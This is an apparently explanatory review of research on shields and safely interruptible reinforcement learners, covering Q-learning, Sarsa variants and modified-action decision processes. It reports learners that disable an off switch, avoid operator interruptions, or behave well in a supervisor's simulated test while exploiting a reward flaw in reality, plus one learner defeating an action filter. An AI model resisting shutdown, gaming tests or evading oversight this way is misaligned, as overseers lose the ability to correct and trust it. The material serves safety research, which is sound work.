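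The third part holds because the filtered process and the original process limited to safe actions have the same equation for their best values, and discounting ensures that this equation has only one solution. The best value in the filtered process is a maximum over all proposals, each of which earns what its filtered version earns. The best safe value in the original process is a maximum over the safe actions. Since the filter maps every proposal to a safe action and every safe action to itself, both maxima cover the same executed actions. The theorem as stated covers deterministic filters, but the argument extends to random substitutes because the average value of safe actions can't exceed the value of the best one.

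Oh and colleagues describe the training data in their proof as "executed tuples", but the action in each tuple is the one the policy proposed. The theorem therefore supports the proposed-action rule. It doesn't cover the executed-action learner that starts from 5. Even with a perfect filter, that learner can earn only 0.9, while the best safe policy earns 3.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that the shield is a perfect filter. If crossing were safe and the shield blocked it by mistake, the proposed-action learner would still converge to stopping, which earns 3, although a safe policy could earn 9. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) makes the general point that errors in a shield can rule out the best safe actions. With an overly cautious shield, Q-learning on proposed actions finds the best policy that the shield permits. How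 far that policy falls short of the best safe policy depends on what the shield wrongly rejects.

Perfect filters are also hard to compute. Oh and colleagues note that the exact method doesn't scale beyond six continuous state dimensions. The observations in their experiments had 40 and 72 dimensions, so they used approximations. A simulated two-wheeled robot had to reach a goal between pillars in one task and drive fast around a circle inside a wall in the other. It learned with soft actor-critic, a deep learning algorithm for continuous actions. Each method was run five times.

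One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a backup policy, to check that the robot could still stop safely. It allowed no safety violations during task training. The other filter used a learned estimate of each state's safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered methods. With either filter, the final return matched or exceeded that of both unfiltered soft actor-critic and another standard method for learning under constraints.

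These results agree with the theorem but don't test its claim of optimality, because nobody knows the best safe return in either task. On the circle task, the robot with the simulating filter earned clearly more than the unfiltered one. A filter can't raise the best return a task allows, so the unfiltered learner had probably not found the best policy. Matching its return would therefore have been weak evidence of optimality.

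The comparison also leaves out the training needed for the filters. Oh and colleagues trained the backup policy for 2 million steps beforehand and compared the methods after 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. A designer can spread the filter's training over several tasks by reusing it where the dynamics and failure conditions are the same, but for a single task most of the training went into the filter.

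## Why does Q-learning ignore interruptions that Sarsa learns to avoid?

A supervisor may occasionally take control of a robot during training but leave it alone afterwards, so the robot should end up with the policy it would have learned without interruptions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) examined which algorithms achieve this. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or earn a bigger reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it in. These interruptions lower the average reward for going outside, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors, although nobody meant to change its task.

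A robot that learns to avoid interruptions might also learn to disable its stop button. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes the goal as a learner that acts as though it will never be interrupted again, no matter how often it has been interrupted. Such a learner neither prevents nor provokes interruptions. MIRI treats this as one part of corrigibility, the broader property of helping one's operators correct the system.

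### Interrupting the policy

Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change of policy and leave the environment as it was. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function I(s), between 0 and 1, determines when to interrupt, for instance when the robot nears a cliff or an operator sends a stop signal.
- The sequence θ_t limits the probability that an interruption takes effect at step t.
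- The interruption policy π_INT chooses the actions while the interruption lasts, such as stepping back from the cliff.

If π is the learner's own policy, the executed action ã has the probability

θ_t I(s) π_INT(ã | s) + (1 − θ_t I(s)) π(ã | s).

θ_t has nothing to do with how often a human presses the button. It is the probability that the learner switches policy once someone has pressed it, so a value below 1 describes a button that sometimes fails.

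Q-learning and Sarsa both train on the action that the environment received, whichever policy chose it. This is the executed-action rule, and the results below depend on it.

The scheme differs slightly from a shield. I(s) depends on the state but not on the proposed action, so an interruption replaces the action whether or not it is safe, whereas a shield replaces only unsafe actions. Langlois and Everitt's later Q-learning theorem covers both schemes.

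The earlier crossing example fits this scheme if an operator replaces the permanent shield and, with probability 0.9, interrupts the learner in state 2 and makes it wait. As before, the rewards are 3 for Stop, 1 for Wait and 10 for Cross, and the discount factor is 0.9. A learner that always proposes Cross then crosses one time in ten on average.

### What "safely interruptible" means

The formal definition compares two ways of continuing from the same point. The learner trains for t steps with interruptions, which then stop for good. Write V*_t for the expected return from there under the best policy and V_t for the expected return if the learner carries on with its own policy. The learner is safely interruptible in the strong sense if, with probability 1,

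V*_t − V_t → 0 as t → ∞.

In the weak sense, only the average of this gap over time has to go to zero. In both senses, the result must hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy, with some sequence θ_t that rises to 1. "Safely" therefore refers to what the learner learns from interruptions, not to whether the interruption policy is safe.

Orseau and Armstrong let θ_t rise to 1 because they want a button that eventually works every time. If it worked every time from the start, the learner might never get to try some actions. The learner also has to stop exploring eventually, or it would never settle on the best policy. Both the rise in θ_t and the decline in exploration must be slow enough that the learner still executes every action in every state infinitely often.

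They give two schedules that meet both requirements. One counts the visits n to each state separately:

ε = c / √n and θ = 1 − c′ / √n,

where ε is the exploration rate and c and c′ are constants above 0 and no greater than 1. The other uses the overall time step t and replaces √n with log t.

The first schedule works because a learner with m actions executes any given one on its n-th visit with a probability of at least

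(1/m) × ε × (1 − θ) = cc′ / (mn).

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent never stops trying any action. If θ rose as fast as 1 − 1/n with the same exploration rate, the terms would shrink like 1/n^1.5, their sum would be finite, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether interruptions can become reliable faster while some guarantee of convergence still holds.

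### Why Q-learning ignores the interruptions

The proof for Q-learning uses the standard convergence argument. It assumes bounded rewards, suitable learning rates and a finite process in which the learner can get from any state to any other. The argument has three steps.

1. Interruptions don't change the expected target for an executed action. The reward and next state depend only on s and ã, and the target uses the highest estimate in s′ whatever the learner does there.
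2. On average, the error in a target is at most γ times the largest error in the table. As long as every entry keeps getting updates, the largest error shrinks towards zero.
3. The estimates therefore approach the best action values of the underlying process. As exploration fades, the learner's own policy picks the action with the highest estimate, which is the best action when nobody interrupts.

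In the crossing example, an interrupted learner waits, receives 1 and credits it to Wait. When a crossing goes through, the learner receives 10 and credits it to Cross. Interruptions make completed crossings rarer but don't change their reward, so the learned value of Cross ends up at 10 and that of Continue at 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the learner chooses Continue.

With the proposed-action rule, Q-learning would not ignore the interruptions. A learner that proposed Cross would receive 1 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, so Cross would be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. Continue would be worth 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, so the learner would stop.

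### Why Sarsa avoids them

Sarsa's target contains the value of the action that the learner takes next, and during an interruption the interruption policy chooses that action. Once exploration has faded, with θ held at a fixed value, Sarsa's estimates settle where

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ θ I(s′) Q_INT(s′) + (1 − θ I(s′)) max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ].

Q_INT(s′) is the average value of the actions that the interruption policy takes in s′. Continue is therefore worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10) = 1.71, while Stop is worth 3, so Sarsa stops.

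| Learner | Value of Continue | Choice in state 1 | Return with interruptions | Return after they end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 9 | Continue | 1.71 | 9 |
| Sarsa | 1.71 | Stop | 3 | 3 |

Sarsa also credits each outcome to the executed action, so it still values Cross at 10. It has learned to avoid state 2, where the operator's interruption replaces its proposal to cross, but it would still propose crossing if it reached that state.

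Sarsa learns to stop only if the operator interrupts more than about 74 per cent of the time, so rare interruptions would not have this effect. But a safely interruptible learner must handle interruption probabilities that rise to 1, and at that point Sarsa's value for Continue is only 0.9.

Orseau and Armstrong prove the failure with a similar process and a discount factor of 0.5. The learner can stay in one state and earn 0.9 per step, for a total of 1.8. It can also earn 1 per step, for a total of 2, by passing through a second state where an interruption removes that step's reward. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the second plan is worth no more than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first state. It then never enters the second state, so it is never interrupted again, but its return remains 0.2 below the best uninterrupted return however long it trains.

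### Safe Sarsa

Sarsa needs only one change to become safely interruptible. In its usual target, r + γ Q(s′, a′), a′ is the action executed in s′. In Safe Sarsa, a′ is drawn from the learner's own policy, even if an interruption causes a different action to be executed. The rest of the update is the same, so the learner still credits the reward to the executed action.

In the example, Safe Sarsa uses Cross as the next action even when the operator makes it wait. The value of Continue therefore rises to 9, as in Q-learning. While Safe Sarsa is still exploring, exploratory mistakes lower its targets, because a′ comes from a policy that sometimes acts at random. This effect disappears as exploration fades, and the estimates then converge to the same values as in Q-learning.

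Safe Sarsa updates the value of the action executed in the last step, using the action proposed in the next state, s′, to estimate future return. A learner behind a post-posed shield already has the data for this update, since its record includes the action it proposed in s′.

### Why a permanent shield falls outside the theorem

In the theorem, θ can approach 1 but can't start at 1. A permanent shield blocks Cross from the first step, which violates the condition that every action be executed infinitely often, for both Q-learning and Safe Sarsa.

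Weakening the shield to meet this condition can defeat its purpose. With θ = 1 − 1/√n, a learner that proposed Cross on every visit to state 2 would cross about 199 times in its first 10,000 visits, and about 2,000 times in its first million. This may be acceptable if an interruption only keeps a robot dry, but not if each crossing risks a crash. The theorem also assumes that the learner can get from any state to any other. Irreparable damage violates this assumption, and designers often install shields to prevent such damage.

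Shielding and safe interruptibility also have different aims. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a paper on drone navigation, places shielding in research on the safety of learned behaviour and safe interruptibility in research on how learners respond to interruptions. A shield can block unsafe actions whatever the policy proposes, whereas safe interruptibility concerns what the policy would do without any interruptions.

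### Slow convergence, neural networks and lost reward

Both theorems describe behavior in the limit, and Möhn, who tested the two algorithms in a simulation, points out that interruptions can still influence a learner before it converges. Convergence can take a very long time. In a state with two actions and c = c′ = 1, the bound in the proof guarantees only about five trials of a given action, on average, in the first 10,000 visits. Reaching ten takes about 270 million visits. A learner may try the action much more often than this, since it also executes the action whenever it rates it highest and nobody interrupts. But the theorem gives no bound on how far the learner's policy may be from the best one after any finite amount of training.

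Möhn tested Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), a variant of Sarsa that passes credit back over several steps, on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. An interruption ended the episode whenever the cart moved more than one unit to the right. With interruptions, the cart's average position moved left from −0.056 to −0.116 under Sarsa(λ) and from −0.074 to −0.160 under Q-learning. That would suggest that Q-learning avoided interruptions at least as much as Sarsa did, but Möhn drew no firm conclusion because the measurements took long to stabilise and left many questions unanswered.

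An earlier version of the experiment seemed to give a clearer result. Möhn explains in a comment, posted as rmoehn, that it included the time after the cart had crossed the line and come back, which only the uninterrupted learner could do. This could make even a learner that ignored interruptions look biased towards the left, so Möhn removed those steps for the later comparison. But in both versions, the interruption changed the environment by ending the episode instead of switching the learner to another policy. The theorem does not predict that Q-learning will ignore such a change.

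Another objection is that ignoring interruptions lowers reward while they last. In the crossing example, Q-learning earns 1.71 per episode during interruptions but could earn 3 by stopping. This tradeoff is intended for temporary interruptions, because the same policy earns 9 once they end. It is a bad tradeoff if the disturbance is permanent and the learner could have avoided it.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a learner that can drink whisky for a reward of 5 on its way to a gold coin worth 50. After drinking, its exploration rate rises to 0.9, so it moves mostly at random and takes much longer to reach the gold. Q-learning values the path after the whisky as though the learner could still walk straight to the coin, so it has no reason not to drink. Sarsa learns that drinking leads to poor results. The update rule doesn't distinguish a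 supervisor's override from self-inflicted damage, so a designer has to decide which disturbances the learner should ignore.

The whisky example also shows that a deep learning system can easily lose the property. Many such systems add up the rewards from several executed steps before they bootstrap, because this speeds up learning. If Q-learning used two-step targets in the crossing example without correcting for the interruptions, the target for Continue would include the reward received in state 2. For a learner that proposes Cross, the target would average 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, the same as Sarsa's value. Leike and colleagues turned off multi-step targets in Rainbow, a deep version of Q-learning, for this reason. With three-step targets, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

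The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa apply to tables, not neural networks. Orseau and Armstrong also go beyond finite tables by adapting a theoretical agent and proving that the adapted version is safely interruptible in the weak sense. This agent goes through a list of all computable deterministic environments, follows the best policy for the first one that fits its experience, and sometimes explores at random. No computer can run it, so the proof shows only that a very capable learner doesn't necessarily resist interruption. The paper leaves open whether all algorithms, including those that search directly for a policy, can easily be made safely interruptible.

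Orseau and Armstrong also point out that ignoring interruptions isn't always the right goal. If a robot shuts down for an hour every night at two, it should finish or secure its work beforehand, but it can't prepare if it acts as though no interruption will come. They think scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### When several learners share an environment

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that a learner can also adapt to interruptions of another learner. In its example, two self-driving cars follow each other on a road too narrow for passing. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, except when Bob's car is so close behind that braking could cause a collision. Bob never takes over. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose some for driving too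 close together. Because Adam's braking slows both cars, Bob's car learns to follow so closely that Adam no longer brakes. Giving each car an algorithm that is safely interruptible when it learns alone doesn't prevent this.

The original definition is hard to apply here because the best policy for one car depends on what the other does, and both keep changing. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility, which concerns individual updates instead of the final policy. It has two conditions:

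- Some sequence θ_t that rises to 1 still lets the learners try every action in every state infinitely often.
- Given the current estimates, the state and the action, the probability of each possible new estimate doesn't depend on θ.

A single Q-learner meets both conditions if its exploration fades slowly enough. The second condition holds at every step of training, which partly answers the objection that the original theorems only describe a limit. But interruptions still affect which entries the learner updates and how often. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that in a game with several stable outcomes, interruptions can push the learners towards one of them.

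With several learners, the result depends on what each one observes. Joint action learners see everyone's executed actions and keep a value for every combination. Q-learning remains dynamically safely interruptible for them because the combination of actions accounts for the effect of any interruption. However, the table grows quickly, and ten learners with four actions each have more than a million combinations in every state.

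Independent learners avoid this by storing values only for their own actions, so each learner treats the others as part of the environment. El Mhamdi and colleagues use a small game to show how this breaks the property. Two learners each choose 0 or 1 and receive a reward of 1 if their choices match. Suppose the second learner chooses 0 in 90 per cent of rounds (the figures are invented). The first learner's average reward for choosing 0 is then 0.9. If an operator forces the second learner to choose 1 in 90 per cent of rounds, the second learner chooses 0 in only 9 per cent of all rounds, and the first learner's average reward for choosing 0 falls to 0.09. The first learner recorded its own executed action correctly every time, but it did not record the action that the operator changed.

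The remedy is to tell all the learners after each step whether any of them was subject to an interruption, and to have them all discard the step if so. In the remaining rounds of the game, the second learner again chooses 0 in 90 per cent of cases. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent Q-learners with this signal are dynamically safely interruptible, provided they explore enough.

Discarding certain data can also introduce a bias. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with two actions worth γ/3 and γ/2. The first sometimes leads to a state where an interruption always occurs, and the designer deletes every interrupted episode. The remaining episodes contain only that action's better outcomes, so its estimated value rises to 2γ/3. The learner then prefers the worse action and is interrupted more often. The bias can persist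 even if interruptions in that state are not quite certain.

El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this bias because they discard single steps and because an interruption in their model does not depend on where the current action leads. Their proof would fail if an operator could label a step as interrupted after seeing its outcome. The proof also covers only tabular learning. They warn that a neural network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the learners into, and suggest training more often on data from long after the last interruption.

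## Does off-policy learning explain how a learner responds to overrides?

A learner's response to overrides depends on which equation its learned values end up satisfying, not on whether it learns off-policy. Leike and colleagues suspected that off-policy learning explains why Q-learning ignores interruptions while Sarsa, which is on-policy, learns to avoid them, but Langlois and Everitt showed that it doesn't. One on-policy version of Sarsa ignores overrides, and Q-learning, though still off-policy, takes them into account when it trains on proposed actions.

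### A decision process with overrides

Langlois and Everitt add one function to the ordinary Markov decision process, P_A(ã | π, s), which is the probability that the environment receives action ã in state s when the learner's policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP). The policy π that proposes actions is the virtual policy, and the resulting distribution of executed actions is the empirical policy. The two are the same if nothing changes the actions.

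For a post-posed shield with fixed substitution probabilities κ, the function is

P_A(ã | π, s) = Σ_a π(a | s) κ(ã | s, a).

The general version allows much more than this because it takes the whole policy as input. It can describe a supervisor who tests the policy in other states before letting it act, or one who tries to interpret a neural network's activations and steps in if they look wrong. It also covers faulty motors, exploration noise and errors from compressing a policy to fit small hardware.

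### Four objectives that overrides pull apart

An ordinary decision process has several equivalent definitions of the best policy. With overrides, they can lead to different policies.

| Objective | Condition | Process it solves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | π maximises E[Σ γᵗ r_t] with overrides in place | The process with overrides | Evolution strategies |
| Bellman optimality | Q(s, ã) = R(s, ã) + γ E[max_a′ Q(s′, a′)] | The underlying process | Q-learning |
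| Virtual policy value | Q(s, ã) = R(s, ã) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from π | The underlying process | Virtual Sarsa |
| Empirical policy value | Q(s, ã) = R(s, ã) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from P_A | In general, neither | Empirical Sarsa |

Under the last three objectives, the policy must also choose the action with the highest Q in every state.

Reward maximisation treats the environment as a black box. An evolution strategy tries out whole policies, measures their returns and moves towards the better ones. It doesn't require a record of which action the environment received, and the return already reflects any reward lost to an override.

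P_A doesn't appear in the Bellman optimality equation, so the equation and its solution are the same as in a process without overrides, even though the learner gathers its data with the overrides switched on.

P_A is also missing from the virtual policy value equation. By the policy improvement theorem, a policy that always picks the action with the highest value under its own value function is optimal for the underlying process. Virtual Sarsa uses the same update as Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa, with the next action drawn from the learner's own policy. This makes it on-policy, yet it converges to the same values as Q-learning.

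Empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa, whose update uses the next action the environment received. For any fixed policy, it learns the correct Q(s, ã), which is the expected return from executing ã now and then following the policy with all its overrides. The error arises when the learner picks the highest-valued action as though the environment were sure to receive it. It therefore accounts for later overrides but not for one in the current step. This is why Sarsa avoided state 2 in the interrupted crossing example but would still have proposed crossing there.

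Langlois and Everitt's convergence theorem for Q-learning has a counterpart for Virtual Sarsa, with the added condition that exploration fades. Both theorems require the learner to execute every action in every state infinitely often, so they apply better to occasional overrides than to a permanent shield.

### When the empirical objective has no solution, or two

Empirical Sarsa's values depend on the overrides, the overrides can depend on the policy, and the policy depends on the values. This loop doesn't always converge. Langlois and Everitt give an example with a single decision state and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns to the same state. If the policy chooses action 3 with certainty, the environment receives action 2 instead. Otherwise, the environment receives whichever action the policy chose.

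If the policy chooses action 1, action 3 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the policy should switch to it. Once the policy chooses action 3 with probability 1, the override starts and the value of action 3 falls to 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, so action 1 looks better again. Mixing the two actions doesn't help, because action 3 remains strictly better as long as its probability is below 1.

Langlois and Everitt do not characterise when the loop is stable. In their example, the override appears suddenly, only when a probability reaches exactly 1. Under a shield with fixed κ, the probabilities of the executed actions change smoothly with those of the policy. A solution therefore exists by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, although the policy may have to randomise between actions of equal value. A learner that breaks ties in a fixed order could still fail to find it.

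Their theorem for Empirical Sarsa states that if a solution exists, it is unique and the learner converges to it. This can't be true for every policy-dependent override. In the crossing example, stopping earns a reward of 3, waiting earns 1 and crossing earns 10. Suppose an operator forces the learner to wait in state 2 with a probability equal to the policy's probability of stopping in state 1. A policy that always continues is never forced to wait, so continuing is worth 9, which is better than stopping. A policy that always stops would always be forced to wait in state 2, so continuing is worth only 0.9, which is worse than stopping. Both policies satisfy the empirical equations, and which one a learner reaches can depend on its starting estimates.

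The proof compares the current estimates with the solution as if both led to the same next action, but different estimates can produce different policies and therefore different overrides. The results for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa don't have this problem, because the next action in their updates tends towards the highest-valued one and is chosen without P_A.

### Two ways to avoid an override

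Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a policy can respond to overrides that reduce its reward. It can steer towards states where overrides are rarer or less restrictive, for instance by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. They say a training objective that favours such policies has an adversarial state incentive. A policy can also choose actions in its current state that don't trigger an override, and they call an objective's tendency to favour this an adversarial policy incentive.

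They find these incentives using influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows from causes to effects and special nodes for decisions and rewards. The override function P_A is one of the nodes. An objective gives the policy a reason to respond to P_A only if two paths lead from P_A to the same reward, one through the policy and one around it. The policy can usefully control the point where the paths meet. The incentive is a policy incentive if they meet before the policy's path reaches a state, and a state incentive if they meet at a state or later.

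Reward maximisation has both incentives. Bellman optimality and virtual policy value have neither, because P_A does not affect the rewards in the process they solve. Empirical policy value has only the state incentive.

"Adversarial" is too strong a word for some of this behaviour. A policy that learns to propose braking because the shield would reject accelerating is responding to a policy incentive, and most shield designers would welcome that. The same incentive becomes dangerous if the policy can get unsafe actions past the shield. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which the learner found inputs that defeated a learned action filter.

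### A supervisor who tests the policy in simulation

To separate the objectives, Langlois and Everitt built a small environment called Simulation-Oversight. The learner first chooses between doing a task in simulation (Sim) or in reality (Real). In 10 per cent of cases it gets the opposite of its choice, which guarantees that it sees both. It can then complete the task as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward function:

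- In Sim, Complete pays 0 and Exploit pays 1.
- In Real, Complete pays 2 and Exploit pays 3.
- Abort pays −3 anywhere and ends the episode.

Whenever the learner enters Real, a supervisor first runs the learner's policy in Sim. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the learner to abort in Real, whatever action it proposes.

The experiment compared Q-learning, both versions of Sarsa and UH-CMA-ES, an evolution strategy designed for noisy returns. Each algorithm had 100 training runs of 10 million steps, and all 100 produced the same policy. The returns in the table follow from the rules above and leave out exploration.

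| Algorithm | First choice | In Sim | In Real | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Sim | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| UH-CMA-ES | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

A policy that chose Real and always completed the task honestly would earn 1.8. The three value-based learners started with this policy because of the order in which they break ties, and training made them worse.

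Q-learning credits the −3 to Abort, because the supervisor executed that action. Its estimate for Exploit in Real comes from the few episodes in which an exploratory action in the simulated test happened to satisfy the supervisor and exploiting then gave a reward of 3. It therefore values choosing Real at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, while in practice the choice yields −2.6. Empirical Sarsa's target includes the forced abort, so it learns that choosing Real gives a low return and chooses Sim. It doesn't learn that exploiting in Sim causes the abort. The evolution strategy does learn this, because it compares the returns of complete policies, but it needed orders of magnitude more training data.

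UH-CMA-ES learns a policy that behaves well when tested and exploits the flaw outside the tests. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here despite their low reward, because their failure makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor. This helps only if somebody notices the failures and corrects the reward function. Until then, the supervisor has to abort almost every episode, which is acceptable only if aborting has few drawbacks.

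A further experiment shows a limitation of Empirical Sarsa in a task with only one decision. A learner chooses among three arms with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The environment then picks an arm with probability proportional to exp(−3π(a)), which favours the arms the policy is least likely to choose. All three value-based learners chose the best arm with certainty and received an average reward of −0.46. UH-CMA-ES gave the worst arm a probability of 65 per cent and the middle arm 33 per cent, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, did worst at −0.54, and Langlois and Everitt left the study of its behaviour to future work.

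### Off-Switch and Whisky-Gold

Langlois and Everitt also ran the four algorithms on two of the grid worlds that Leike and colleagues designed. In Off-Switch, the shortest way to the goal passes through a cell where a supervisor may stop the learner for the rest of the episode. The learner can take a detour to press a button that disables the off switch, but a designer doesn't want it to do so. In Whisky-Gold, drinking whisky on the way to the gold makes the learner's later movements largely random.

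They changed Off-Switch so that an interruption moves the learner to an extra cell it can't leave, which makes later interruptions depend only on its current position. They also shrank the Whisky-Gold grid from 6 by 3 cells to 4 by 2. Random steps do little harm on such a small grid, so they biased these steps away from the gold. After the whisky, a random move replaces the proposed one 90 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of the random moves go down or left.

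| Algorithms | Off switch | Whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Left alone | Drunk |
| Empirical Sarsa and UH-CMA-ES | Disabled | Avoided |

No algorithm behaved well in both environments. Some leave the off switch alone because they ignore overrides, but this also makes them ignore the whisky's effect on their actions. The other two account for overrides, so they avoid the whisky but press the button. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) likewise describes Empirical Sarsa as trying to disable the off switch.

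The Off-Switch results are less clear than they look in the table. With a learning rate that shrank at each visit, the loss from a permanent interruption spread through the estimates extremely slowly, so Langlois and Everitt fixed the rate at 0.1, which violates the conditions of the convergence theorem. Late in training, Virtual Sarsa became more likely to press the button. They attribute this to the fixed rate, and they also saw individual runs switch back and forth. The table records only whether the final policy moves towards the button or the whisky at its first real choice. The paper also describes the training inconsistently, with 15 runs and 100 million steps in the main text but 10 runs of 10 million steps in the appendix.

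### Recording the action before the override

All of these Q-learning results assume that the learner records the executed action. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky in Whisky-Gold if it recorded the action before modification. It would then treat the random movements as part of the environment, where proposing "right" after drinking usually leads somewhere else. The maximum in the target would be taken over the values of proposals, which account for these movements, so Q-learning would learn the low value of the path through the whisky. The same change in Off-Switch would teach Q-learning to press the button.

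A designer can therefore use one algorithm to get the desired behaviour in both environments, by recording the executed action in Off-Switch and the proposed action in Whisky-Gold. If one environment had both a supervisor and whisky, and the supervisor's correction came first, the learner could record the action after that correction but before the whisky's effect. It would then ignore the supervisor and still avoid the whisky.

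The choice of record and the choice of next action together determine what a learner accounts for:

| Action credited | Next action in the target | Overrides the learner accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Executed | Highest-valued, or drawn from the policy | None |
| Executed | Executed | Later ones only |
| Proposed | Highest-valued, or the next proposal | Current and later ones |

The last row applies only when the override can be treated as part of the environment. According to Langlois and Everitt, this requires the override to depend only on the current state and what the policy does in that state. An ordinary post-posed shield meets this condition because κ depends only on s and a.

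Their condition needs one refinement for policies that randomise. Recording a single proposed action is enough only if the override depends on that action. In the three-armed problem, the override depends only on the policy's probabilities in the current state, not on which arm the policy drew, so under any given policy all three proposals earn the same on average. Recording the proposed arm would therefore not help, and the learner would have to treat the entire set of probabilities as its action.

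Simulation-Oversight does not meet the condition, because what happens in Real depends on the policy in Sim. Q-learning on proposed actions would still learn that Exploit gives more reward than Complete in Sim, and that nearly everything it proposes in Real ends in an abort. It would choose Sim and exploit, as Empirical Sarsa did. To do better, it would have to give up a reward of 1 in Sim to improve what happens in Real, and no action value in Sim reflects that benefit.

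*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a more general version of this result by Bell and colleagues (2021), who proved that value-based learners in policy-dependent environments cannot converge to a policy that isn't ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if its actions still look best once the environment has responded to that policy. The policy that UH-CMA-ES found is not ratifiable, because even with the supervisor's reaction taken as given, completing the task in Sim gives a reward of 0 while exploiting gives 1. A value-based learner that reached this policy would move away from it.

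### Later objections and extensions

The incentive analysis has drawn more criticism than the convergence results. *Discovering Agents* (2022) questions whether anyone can reliably infer incentives from such diagrams, and lists Langlois and Everitt's paper among the applications in doubt. Its example is a recommender system that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user. The diagram shows no incentive to influence the user's opinions. The same diagram also describes a system whose designers fit the model to past clicks, but in that system users' reactions to recommendations also affect the reward, which creates the incentive.

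*Discovering Agents* concludes that the method is trustworthy only if the agent's own decision rules are the only part of the system that adapts to the rest. A fixed shield meets this requirement, but a supervisor who rewrites the rules after watching the trained policy violates it. The criticism does not affect the results about learned values, because Langlois and Everitt derive those results from the equations and use the diagrams only to interpret them.

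The same work redraws the MAMDP diagram. Langlois and Everitt drew the policy as an ordinary variable with an arrow from the override function, which could be read to mean that the agent sees the override before it acts. In the new version, the agent sees only the state, and its decision rule adapts to the override function during training. The executed action in each step now depends on the decision in that step, which fits a shield but doesn't cover a supervisor who tests the policy elsewhere.

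*MONA* (2025) applies the incentive method to different training objectives, comparing ordinary reinforcement learning with a method that trains each action on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The ordinary learner has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while the second learner has an incentive to control only the immediate results of its action. Here too the incentive follows from the objective, although the paper doesn't deal with overrides.

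Langlois and Everitt's theorems assume the learner sees the full state. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* extends the MAMDP to learners that see only part of the state and rely on memory, so that P_A depends on the history as well as the policy. In the simulated task, a drone must reach its destination among ten moving aircraft while a supervisor sometimes takes over the steering. Each interrupted flight is paired with an uninterrupted one that has the same starting conditions and random seed.

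A policy without memory behaves the same in a given state whether or not someone has just overridden it. The drone's policy behaved differently after an override because its memory had kept updating on observations from manoeuvres it hadn't chosen. To isolate this effect, the researchers copied the memory from an interrupted flight into a matching uninterrupted flight at the moment the policy would have regained control. The collision rate rose by 4.6 per cent, even though the aircraft's position was unchanged.

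A single long override caused more failures than several short ones. Among flights whose twins succeeded, 48 per cent failed after one override of 20 steps, compared with about 30 per cent after four overrides of five steps each. Clearing the policy's memory afterwards made collisions more frequent, because it also erased information about the traffic.

Performance improved when the policy received its own last proposal and a signal that someone had overridden it, through a network redesigned to process this information separately. The best of three such designs cut collisions after the override by about 74 per cent and lost flights by about 69 per cent. These results come from a simplified two-dimensional simulation, but they show that the training objective alone does not determine how the policy responds to overrides.

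## What bias arises when a policy gradient is computed from the executed action?

A policy-gradient method adjusts a policy's parameters θ directly, without needing a table of action values. It makes actions more likely after a high return and less likely after a low one. When the shield overrides an action, the update can use either the proposed action or the executed one. Using the executed action without changing anything else in the method can make the updates wrong even on average.

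### Why the proposed action gives the right gradient

Take a task with a single decision. The policy proposes a with probability π(a | s), and q(s, a) is the expected return after that proposal, including whatever the shield does to it. The expected return is J = Σ_a π(a | s) q(s, a). Its gradient, written ∇, shows how J changes with θ:

1. Only π depends on θ, so ∇J = Σ_a ∇π(a | s) q(s, a).
2. Because ∇π = π ∇log π, this equals Σ_a π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) q(s, a).
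3. The result is an average over proposed actions. The learner can estimate it by multiplying ∇log π(a | s), called the score, by the return it observed, and averaging over many trials.

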